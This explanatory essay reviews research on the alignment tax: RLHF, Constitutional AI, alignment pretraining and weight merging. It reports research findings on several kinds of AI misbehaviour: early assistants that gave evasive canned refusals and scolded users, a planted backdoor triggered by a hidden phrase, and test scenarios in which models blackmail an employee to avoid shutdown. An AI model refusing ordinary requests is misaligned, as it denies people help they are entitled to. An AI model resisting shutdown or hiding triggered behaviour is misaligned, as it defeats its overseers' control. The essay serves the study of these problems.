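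Another concerns the format of the multiple-choice questions. Testers commonly either measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, or list the answers in the prompt and have the model pick one. Anthropic listed them. This tended to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones, and it made some results improve so suddenly with size that Bai and colleagues called the appearance "arguably misleading". They don't say how much the format changed the difference between aligned and unaligned models. It could have enlarged the bonus, since picking from a list takes some instruction-following, which RLHF had taught.

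The coding results are the most informative about where the bonus comes from. Anthropic gave its Python models the ordinary RLHF training, which contained hardly any code. HumanEval scores fell for small models and rose for large ones, so training in conversation had improved large models' programming. RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, so to be fair to the unaligned model, Bai and colleagues tried ten combinations of sampling settings for each 52B model and used the best. They also allowed up to 100 attempts at each problem, counting it as solved if any attempt worked, and the RLHF model stayed ahead throughout.

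But the improvement was modest, and a prompt did slightly better. When the researchers gave the 52B code model a version of the 2021 prompt with a couple of programming examples, it beat the RLHF model at many of the attempt counts tested. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, and a couple of examples can hardly teach a model Python it doesn't know. The unaligned model must therefore have already been able to write these better programs, though the test without the added prompt hadn't shown this.

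So at least part of the alignment bonus is easier access to abilities the base model already had. The few-shot results also support this. The aligned model's advantage disappeared once the base model had worked examples, which show it what kind of answer the tester wants.

Bai and colleagues also ask whether RLHF in general teaches new skills or concentrates the model on a part of what it could already do. They found that for much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to √D_KL, where D_KL is now the divergence of the trained model from its starting point. This is expected when the changes to the model are small, because the reward then grows in proportion to the size of the change and D_KL in proportion to its square. They conjecture that in this range, RLHF may be selecting from what the model already did.

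Easier access is still valuable, and Leike's conversion into inference compute gives a rough estimate of its value. Bai and colleagues had the distilled 52B model write up to 64 answers to each prompt and used a preference model to pick the best. By their own very rough comparison, their final RLHF models were at least as helpful with a single answer as the distilled model was with 64. If so, the distilled model would need about 64 times as much compute to match the RLHF model, whose tax is therefore about −98%. This is a gain in usability for people who type ordinary requests, and it is much smaller for a programmer who already knows how to prompt a base model.

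When the prompt contained faulty code, the RLHF models wrote no better programs than the code models they started from, although a helpful assistant would presumably try to write correct code anyway. RLHF made the models better at distinguishing popular from unpopular answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, but worse at predicting the text of the answers. Bai and colleagues also suggest that a truly helpful model should do as well without examples as an unaligned one does with them. Their models fell very far short. Even on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, RLHF closed slightly less than half of the gap to that standard.

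### The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

InstructGPT's training had put helpfulness first and largely left harmlessness for later. Anthropic trained for both, and could measure how far they conflict.

Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share that concerned harmlessness from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then tested how often each model agreed with the crowdworkers. Models trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness scored far below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, when tested on the other.

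A model that had learned nothing about harm would score about 50%, so these models had learned something systematically wrong for the other task. In the harmful conversations, the reply that does more of what the user asks is usually worse, and a model that has learned to reward compliance will pick it nearly every time. Likewise, a model that has learned to reward caution will prefer an evasive reply to a useful one when somebody asks for help with an essay.

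Training on a mixture mostly solved this, and more easily for large models. In a second experiment the researchers kept all the data and changed the weights in the training objective:

L = L_helpfulness + λ · L_harmlessness

Training reduces the error L, and a larger λ gives mistakes about harm more weight. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues suspect that preference models first classify a request as reasonable or harmful and then apply the appropriate standard. If a large model makes this distinction more reliably, there is less of a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

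Developers still describe the problem this way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the two goals as conflicting when a user asks how to make a bomb, and says that most safeguards work by making the model better at distinguishing harmful cases from harmless ones.

A good preference model doesn't guarantee a good assistant. Early in the project, many of Anthropic's RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. This happened because "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores well on nearly every harmful request, whereas being helpful requires a different answer each time.

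The way Anthropic collected its data made this worse. Crowdworkers always chose the more harmful reply, so their conversations became steadily worse and the data contained few examples of a good reply to a bad request, such as explaining what is wrong with it. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. Some of the loss in usability therefore came from how the data was collected rather than from harmlessness itself. Anthropic's next method, Constitutional AI, further reduced the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but Bai and colleagues expected some of it to remain.

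Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict inside the network. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's published comparisons, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. On some tests of judging helpfulness, the harmlessness models again did far worse than chance. On one set of easy pairs, they chose the better answer 18% of the time, compared with 87% for the helpfulness models. On requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, the harmlessness models were right 6% of the time. But on four sets of pairs designed to penalise answers that only look helpful, they were right 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% for the helpfulness models.

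Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the neurons that were most active for each goal. Nearly half were the same for both, though these shared neurons made up less than 5% of the network. Copying the shared neurons' activity from a helpfulness model into a combined one shifted its judgements in one direction, and copying it from a harmlessness model shifted them in the other. The two goals seem to compete for the same small part of the network. A larger network may have room to keep them separate, which would fit Anthropic's finding, but the study included no large models.

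### The missing helpful-only model

Bai and colleagues concluded from the benchmark results that there is little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. They based this on a comparison of a base model with a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Isolating the effect of the harmlessness training would require a comparison with a helpful-only model.

Anthropic had such models and compared them with the combined ones by asking crowdworkers which replies they preferred, but it reported results on the seven benchmarks and the coding test only for models trained on both kinds of data. The bonus may therefore come entirely from the helpfulness training, with the harmlessness training adding nothing or even reducing it.

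The crowdworkers' choices suggest that training for harmlessness made the assistant less helpful. When they judged helpfulness alone, they preferred the helpful-only models. So although the assistant had a negative tax on benchmarks relative to the base model, it had a positive tax on helpfulness relative to the helpful-only one. But it was much harder to provoke into harmful replies.

One smaller comparison instead favored the combined model over the helpful-only model. Anthropic paid professional writers to compose good answers, and crowdworkers preferred the combined model's answers to the writers' 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpful-only model's. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the writers' prompts, which differed from the usual conversations.

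Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models allow the right kind of comparison, although they score answers instead of writing them. On 17 tests of judging helpfulness, the models trained only on helpfulness data were right 51% of the time on average, and those also trained on harmlessness data were right 50% of the time. The change on individual tests ranged from a loss of about 7 points on one set of easy conversations to a gain of about 7 on one set of mathematical answers.

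The bonus also measures only performance. Anthropic doesn't subtract the labor and compute needed to collect more than 100,000 human comparisons, train a preference model and run the reinforcement learning.

### Whether the size trend has held

In 2022, a 13-billion-parameter model was large enough to gain from alignment. Recent comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions don't show today's small models losing from fine-tuning and the largest gaining the most, as we would expect if the trend were a general law.

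*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the small models gained the most. Fine-tuning raised the 3B Llama 3 model from 29% to 67% and the 3B SmolLM model from 72% to 86%. The scores of four larger models, with 14 billion to 1 trillion parameters, changed by −0.8 to +3.6 points with one automatic grader and by −10.8 to +7.2 points with another. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, most of the medium-sized and large base models beat their fine-tuned versions even when both had worked examples.

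Some of the base models' advantage may come from how the models were tested. Each model had 20 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer. Munjal and colleagues made each base model begin its attempts with different words, but sampled the fine-tuned models at random. Twenty varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one than twenty similar ones. The fine-tuning also combined many kinds of training, including practice in mathematics, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The study is good evidence that the pattern of 2022 doesn't hold for fine-tuning in general, but weak evidence about alignment.

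Results on a set of Polish exam questions are similar. According to *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), fine-tuning raised the score of the 8B Llama 3 model by 3.5 points and that of the 70B model by 1.8. The Yi-1.5 models gained 0.5 points at 9B and 0.3 at 34B. The change since 2022 is likely due in part to developers training small models on far more text, which makes an 8B model today much more capable than Anthropic's 13B model was, and no longer fine-tuning them on feedback collected with a model many times larger.

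Model size seems to matter little for refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) defines its safety tax as a model's refusal rate on sensitive questions minus its rate on benign ones. Among instruction-tuned models, these rates were 23.9% and 12.4% respectively, a tax of 11.5 points. Across 17 models of known size, the correlation between size and tax was 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The training procedure mattered more, and in two families of open models, refusals of sensitive questions increased with each further stage of fine-tuning.

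Canale instead studied how the effort to correct a fault grows with model size. Before seeing any results, Canale registered the methods and the rules for interpreting the results, which left little room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Canale studied three of the four faults in base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, using seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the fourth in instruction-tuned models from the same family, using five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion. To correct each fault separately, Canale left each model's original parameters unchanged and trained a small added set, at most 2% of the total.

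For the first three faults, each question had two possible answers. For truthfulness, the target was at most 10% false answers on TruthfulQA. For what Canale calls stated dispositions, it was at most 5% risky answers to questions on topics such as seeking power or resisting correction. For sycophancy, it was at most 55% agreement with a view the user had just stated. The fourth fault was a backdoor that Canale had planted, which made the model give a hostile reply whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Effort was the amount of training needed for the model to meet the target at two successive checks, with its MMLU score still within 2 points of its starting score.

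As with the text classifiers, Canale fits the compute required to N^α, where N is the model's size. The compute per training example is proportional to N, so α = 1 means every model needs the same number of examples. If α is below 1, correction takes a shrinking share of a compute budget that grows with the model. The table includes the classifiers for comparison.

| Fault to correct | α (interval) | Compute for a model ten times larger | Canale's verdict |
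|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | × 0.9 | Scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | × 3.0 | Scaling helps |
| Weakness to attacks (classifiers) | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.89) | × 4.0 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | × 7.8 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | × 10.2 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | – | Undetermined |

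The smallest model behaved much like Anthropic's small models. It lost general ability while Canale was correcting it, and in five of six runs on truthfulness and dispositions, it never met the target without losing more than 2 points on MMLU. In a replication with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the smallest one failed every time. So there is still a capability tax on very small models, at least with this method.

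Most of the advantage of size came from the lower end of the range. Without the two smallest models, the exponent for dispositions rises from 0.48 to 0.71. Near 72 billion parameters, the fitted curves for both dispositions and truthfulness have a slope of about 1, with wide margins of error, so a still larger model might gain nothing. The truthfulness result also depends heavily on the models' error rates before any correction, when the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest only 12%, which is already close to the target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent was 0.57, and its interval reached 1.

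Sycophancy got worse with model size but did not become clearly harder to correct. Uncorrected models agreed with the user 61% of the time at the smallest size and 96% at the largest. The only registered run at 72B needed unusually long training, but two further runs did not. Including them lowered the exponent to 0.83, which is still too uncertain to support a conclusion.

How hard the backdoor was to remove depended much more on whether the defender knew the trigger than on the model's size. When the defender knew it, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor from every model Canale tested, but otherwise the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Testing such a model only with ordinary prompts would not have revealed the backdoor.

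Canale makes no claim about frontier models, the most capable ones available. The largest model in the study has 72 billion parameters, the questions have only two possible answers, and the measure of effort excludes the work of finding the faults. The study also measures the training needed to reach a safety target, whereas Anthropic measured the change in test scores after a fixed procedure. Larger models could therefore need relatively less training to correct and still lose points on tests, or could gain points even if they needed relatively more.

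## Constitutional AI: less harm at a given level of helpfulness

Anthropic's first assistants often answered sensitive questions with a canned refusal, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method meant to fix this and to reduce the need for human labels. The method replaced human judgements about harm with those of a language model working from a short list of written principles, the "constitution". The paper reported that the resulting assistant was less harmful than an equally helpful one trained by RLHF.

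### Critique and revision

The method starts from a helpful-only model. The researchers gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. For example, they asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, a question OpenAI had earlier put to InstructGPT, and the model gave tips. They then told it to point out anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote that it had given practical advice on committing a crime. When they told it to rewrite the answer in light of this critique, the new version advised against stealing and mentioned food banks for people who can't afford groceries.

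Each principle is written as a pair of instructions, one to critique and one to revise. There were 16 principles, many of them similar, and the researchers drew one at random for each of four rounds. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In the fourth round on the grocery question, for example, the model wrote that a frank discussion of illegality might be too intense for young children. Large models did about as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision.

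The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the original prompts paired with the revised answers, so that it would give the better answer straight away. To preserve helpfulness, they also included the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests. The critiques and revisions use compute only while the training data is being made, so the finished assistant needs no more compute per word than before.

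The revisions already traded helpfulness for harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues scored them with preference models trained on human feedback, the harmlessness score rose with every round and the helpfulness score fell, as expected from Anthropic's earlier experiments.

### Comparisons made by a language model

For the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model judged them. The judge's prompt contained the conversation, a principle for choosing the less harmful answer, and the two answers, labelled A and B. Bai and colleagues didn't just record which one it chose. They used the probabilities it gave to the two labels:

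p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, then p = 0.75, and the preference model learns to predict that A wins 75% of the time. This worked much better than rounding p to 0 or 1, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly accurate.

Crowdworkers still supplied all the helpfulness comparisons. The preference model learned from 135,296 of these and from 182,831 comparisons about harm made by an AI. Reinforcement learning then worked as in ordinary RLHF.

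In one variant, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. This pushed the probabilities it gave the options close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant trained on those choices gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

Too much of this training also made some models scold users or, in most replies to harmful prompts, tell them they were valued and cared for. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

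### Reading the helpfulness and harmlessness scores

Crowdworkers compared the finished assistants in conversations where two models answered at each turn and the worker chose the better answer. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. Bai and colleagues converted the choices into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. A model that leads another by d points is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, or about 64% for a lead of 100 points.

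The paper's main figure plots harmlessness against helpfulness for the 52-billion-parameter models. Each training method appears as a curve because the figure includes several checkpoints from each run. The helpful-only model is at the helpful end of the range but is the least harmless of the trained assistants. The RLHF model trained for both goals is less helpful and less harmful. The constitutional models are less harmful than both at a given level of helpfulness. The version whose judge reasoned step by step seems slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version without reasoning.

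Bai and colleagues describe the curves as rough outlines of a Pareto frontier for each method. Their method moved the frontier outward relative to RLHF, another alignment method. Someone who wants only helpfulness would still choose the helpful-only model. They write that the constitutional models do very well on harmlessness "without a great cost to their helpfulness", which is a claim that the tax is small.

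The usability tax is clearly negative relative to a base model, as it was for the earlier assistants. The constitutional model was more helpful and less harmful than the base model even before reinforcement learning.

The main text of the paper reports no standard tests of ability, such as MMLU or HumanEval. It includes 438 questions about which of two answers is better, but these measure how well a model can judge answers. The experiment therefore does not measure whether constitutional training made the assistant worse at mathematics, programming or recalling facts.

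### How the raters' instructions affected the result

The vertical axis reflects evasiveness as well as harm. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question over the evasive one. Anthropic had collected the RLHF model's training data under older instructions, which tended to reward evasion. The crowdworkers thus judged the RLHF model by a standard that contradicted its training data.

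The RLHF model's harmlessness Elo fell late in training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to its growing evasiveness. They used a separate model to predict how harmful a human would rate each conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4. On 64 hand-picked prompts, with 256 answers to each, the RLHF model's predicted harmfulness fell steadily during training, as did that of the constitutional models. The helpful-only model's rose. The late fall in the RLHF model's Elo therefore seems to reflect the way it refused requests rather than an increase in harm.

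Some of the constitutional models' advantage is probably of the same kind. A refusal that includes a reason and suggests an alternative is better for the user than "I can't answer that", so the gain is real, but it is in usability. The missing comparison is with an RLHF model trained on new labels from people told to prefer non-evasive answers. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from AI judges and written principles, and how much from asking for better refusals.

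A small replication gives some idea of how much helpfulness a model loses through harmlessness training. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3-8B to follow instructions and then applied a version of the constitutional method, using DPO with GPT-4o as the judge. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 (9.8%).

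Nearly all of that loss was in the second turn, where the score fell by 19%, compared with 3% in the first. Zhang also found that the model sometimes kept repeating its closing pleasantries, and traced the fault to repeated emojis in the revised answers. This suggests that noisy training data caused part of the tax. Zhang's fine-tuning on revised answers also used only harmful questions, whereas Anthropic had mixed in ordinary requests to protect helpfulness. A more careful replication might well have found a smaller loss, so 9.8% is a poor estimate of the loss the method makes unavoidable.

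### The saving in human labels

Constitutional AI reduces the development cost of harmlessness training. With RLHF, a developer would have to pay people to make 182,831 comparisons about harm, and pay for new ones whenever the definition of harm changed. With the constitutional method, the developer rewrites a principle and runs the judge again. The method also spares crowdworkers some of the unpleasant work of reading harmful answers.

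People still wrote the principles, the worked examples that showed the model how to critique and revise its responses, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. A language model generated the other 140,335 prompts.

Constitutional AI replaced some human labour with computation. For each harmful prompt, a model wrote an initial answer, four critiques and four revisions, or about 1.6 million pieces of text in total before the comparisons began. Bai and colleagues don't report what the labels or the computation cost, but a language model can produce this much text far faster than people can rate it.

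Here too, the size of the saving depends on the reference model. Constitutional training still costs more than training a helpful-only model, which needs no comparisons about harm. But it costs less than harmlessness training with human labels, which was the realistic alternative for a company that had already decided to train for harmlessness.

### Values outside the plot

A plot of helpfulness against harmlessness may also miss other effects of training. Training an assistant to avoid harm could make it more deferential, more conventional or more inclined to moralise, but the plot would show these changes only if they affected the raters' choices. Two models at the same point on the plot could therefore behave very differently.

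*Value Alignment Tax* tries to measure such side effects. It introduces a dataset of 29,568 items, each combining a social situation, an action and a value that the action expresses or suppresses. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which has ten broad groups, including security, power, tradition and hedonism. A model rates each action on a five-point scale before and after an attempt to strengthen or weaken one target value.

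For every situation s and value v, the change is

δ_s(v) = E_after(v) − E_before(v)

where E is the model's support for the value in that situation. The researchers then calculate R_uw, the rank correlation between the changes in values u and w across all the situations. If support for tradition tends to rise in the same situations where support for security rises, their correlation is positive. The overall tax is

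nVAT = ‖R‖_F / √10

where ‖R‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations and 10 is the number of values.

The researchers studied four models, and in most experiments they steered them with two, four or eight examples in the prompt. Similar gains on the target value could come with different amounts of change in other values, which a test of the target alone would have missed. With two examples promoting security, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 0.08 on that value with a tax of 0.11, while GPT-4o-mini gained 0.07 with a tax of 0.15. When the researchers trained a Qwen model with DPO to value power less, one checkpoint gained 0.125 with a tax of 0.131, and a later one had a smaller gain of 0.109 and a higher tax of 0.158. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the values most entangled with the others.

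The measured effects are small, however. The tax ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 across all the prompting experiments, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02. These figures must exclude each value's correlation with itself, since including it would make the tax at least 1. By the formula, they then correspond to a typical correlation of about 0.03 to 0.05 between changes in two different values.

The word "tax" is also questionable here, because the measure counts every coordinated change, good or bad. In a 2026 post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reported that mixing a small amount of data about beneficial traits into a model's reinforcement learning improved its results on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice. Such coordinated improvements could raise the Value Alignment Tax, although most developers would welcome them. The Value Alignment Tax study gives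 developers more reason to measure additional values than to conclude that unmeasured ones get worse.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

The 2022 method taught a model by correcting its answers. Several newer methods also train it on documents before it becomes an assistant. The idea is that a base model picks up expectations about how an AI behaves from its training text, where much of the writing about AI is stories and articles about it going wrong, and that better text could change those expectations.

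*Alignment Pretraining* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. For one model, the researchers added synthetic documents equal to about 1% of this total. These documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction, described AI systems choosing the right action in high-stakes situations and explained why. Another model received documents in which the AI chose wrongly, and a third was trained on data with most discussion of AI filtered out.

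The test consisted of 4,174 questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had generated matching documents, about 2,800 per question. On those questions, the base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the good examples did so 9% of the time. Filtering reduced the rate to 31%, and bad examples raised it to 51%. On the questions without matching documents, the good examples still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answers.

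All the models then received the same assistant training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on the good examples chose it 9% of the time.

The paper calls the effect on general capabilities "marginal". The table below gives the scores after assistant training, in percent. The last two columns are for models that received good examples only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it.

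| Test | No added documents | Throughout | Midtraining only | Extra stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
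| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The average loss is a modest two to four points, but scores on ARC-Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points. PIQA questions have two answers, so guessing would give 50%. The fall from 66% to 55% on PIQA therefore removes about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing, which is a larger loss than "marginal" suggests.

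The documents may not have caused the whole loss. Adding them throughout training also changed the order of the other data, and the researchers were able to do only one training run of each kind, so they don't know how much the scores would vary by chance. They also point out that the developers of the original web dataset had tuned it on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores.

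Adding the documents late seems to be the better trade-off, because it gave nearly the same safety with about half the loss in capability. In a comparison of the stages, the finished models chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time with late documents and 13.2% of the time with documents throughout training. The extra stage used about 500 million tokens of the documents, less than a tenth as many as training with them throughout.

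In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments, based on a constitution, into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token training set, which increased the token count by only 0.55%. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model followed the constitution better than an ordinary one and chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often.

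Abilities generally held up, but they dropped slightly in the models that saw the comments during midtraining, whether or not those models had also seen them earlier. A smaller experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models found no such drop. Minder and colleagues think the drop could be due to chance, or that the network could have given up some capacity for storing facts in order to represent the desired character. Late training had a smaller alignment tax in one study and a larger one in the other, so neither result is a good basis for a rule about timing.

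### Does the safety gain last?

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a much more capable model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. It trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of good examples and another on as many tokens of bad ones, and left a third unchanged. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training. Their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on programming contests didn't differ significantly.

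The performance tax was therefore about zero, but this means little because the gain in safety was also small. The good examples helped on multiple-choice questions like those in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples behaved about as well as the one trained on bad examples on most tests. When the models acted as agents, all three behaved similarly on average.

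In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that the effect can also be easy to undo. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who assign crews to trading ships by following a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned the models on examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit, the rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

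A developer may therefore have to keep training on safety data to preserve the gain. Minder and colleagues found that further training on chemistry texts weakened their models' values and made the models less resistant to attempts to bypass their safety training. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the chemistry data restored most of what the models had lost. This reverses the InstructGPT remedy, since old safety data protects alignment while the model is trained in new abilities.

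### Anthropic's current use of its constitution

Anthropic's constitution has grown from a list of principles into a long description of the character and values the company wants its assistant Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes part of that training. Claude writes documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably, and Anthropic trains a base model on both. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on good answers to difficult questions before training it with reinforcement learning. It has used these techniques in every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5.

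The researchers tested the approach with fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the material targeted such scenarios. In experiments with a smaller model, the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

One of the fine-tuning datasets still uses the 2022 idea. In it, users face ethical dilemmas and Claude gives advice. Claude drafts an answer, rereads it alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrites it. A model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of the test scenarios, compared with 19% for one trained on the first drafts. The dataset had only 3 million tokens, yet it worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. Better data can therefore greatly reduce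 the compute needed for fine-tuning, though generating and checking it takes extra work.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a similar saving in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about a written specification of good behaviour, then fine-tuned them on example conversations. The rate of harmful actions in scenarios like the blackmail test fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach a given level of safety. The advantage shrank when the fine-tuning data was plentiful and included the model's reasoning. In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a Google DeepMind team has since tried a similar combination on Gemini 3 Flash and found the example conversations effective at making the traits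 robust.

Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report general capability scores in these posts. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic appears to have published no comparison between a Claude model trained on the constitution and an otherwise identical one without that training. It may well have made them internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether the performance tax on Claude is positive, zero or negative.

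The nearest public evidence comes from a much smaller model and a different constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b first on documents about a set of five rules, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, using Claude as the judge. Roger works at Anthropic. Scores on GPQA and on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell after the training on documents but were close to their original levels by the end.

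Despite the recovery, the constitutional training may have weakened some of the model's abilities. Khursheed and colleagues mixed mathematics and programming problems into the later stages, and practice on these may have offset any loss. The reference model, the original gpt-oss-20b, had no extra training. Testing this would require training a second copy of gpt-oss-20b on the same problems without the constitution and checking whether it scored higher than the constitutionally trained model.

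## Merging model weights: how much of the loss is forgetting

When OpenAI mixed pretraining data into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, it treated the lower test scores as forgetting. A network uses the same parameters for many skills. Each training step adjusts them to improve the answers to the current examples, without protecting skills those examples don't use. Alignment data contains little French, so a model can get worse at translating French without its training error increasing.

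Forgetting is one of several reasons an aligned model may score lower. The model may also answer in a different style, decline some questions, or have learned behaviour that conflicts with the old skill. A developer can hope to restore a forgotten skill and keep the alignment, but not if the two conflict.

### Averaging two models

The cheapest treatment for forgetting is to average the model's parameters before and after alignment:

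θ_merged = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Here θ is the full list of parameters and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the aligned model. If a parameter was 0.50 before alignment and 0.80 after it, then α = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56. Merging repeats this calculation for every parameter. It requires no further training, and the merged model needs no extra compute to answer.

Averaging the weights of the aligned model and the earlier one works because the aligned model started as a copy, and fine-tuning usually leaves it close enough to the original that the models in between also work. Averaging two unrelated networks would produce nonsense, because a parameter in one has no counterpart in the other.

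Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared weight averaging with other remedies. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model OpenLLaMA on chatbot conversations, then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's preference comparisons. In their main method, they trained the model on its own answers, selected by best-of-n sampling. They used the model fine-tuned on conversations as the baseline, so they measured only the tax from preference training.

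As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while scores on common-sense questions rose and then fell. Lin and colleagues tried stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters or to the answers, and training only a small set of added parameters (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). All of these reduced the losses, but also the reward. Averaging model weights gave a better trade-off between reward and lost abilities than nearly every alternative.

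Merging also did better than replaying pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed data was four times as large as the alignment data. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because the replayed data covers only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, while the old parameters were learned from all of it.

The effect of averaging depended on which layers the researchers averaged. When they averaged only the first 8 of the network's 26 layers and kept the rest as they were in the aligned model, both the reward and the test scores improved. Their explanation is that early layers represent basic things that every task needs, such as the meanings of words. The two models have learned somewhat different versions of these, and the average can draw on both.

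They therefore developed a variant that chooses a separate α for each part of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open model aligned with DPO, the variant raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The share of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4's own also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. The average α was 0.2, which by their formula leaves 80% of the weight on the model from before preference training. These gains are small, and Lin and colleagues say their method doesn't eliminate the tax.

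They also didn't test separately whether the merged models still declined harmful requests. Sun and colleagues did, because they used averaging as a baseline for their own method. These are their scores for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct before supervised safety training, after it, and after averaging the two models' weights. Higher is better on every test.

| Test | Before | After | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
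| StrongREJECT (refusing harmful requests) | 56.6 | 97.3 | 77.3 |
| WildChat (safety in real users' conversations) | 15.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3 | 57.1 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Averaging the weights recovered about two thirds of the lost ability to follow instructions but removed about half of the safety gain. This is slightly better than an even exchange, but the loss of safety is still substantial.

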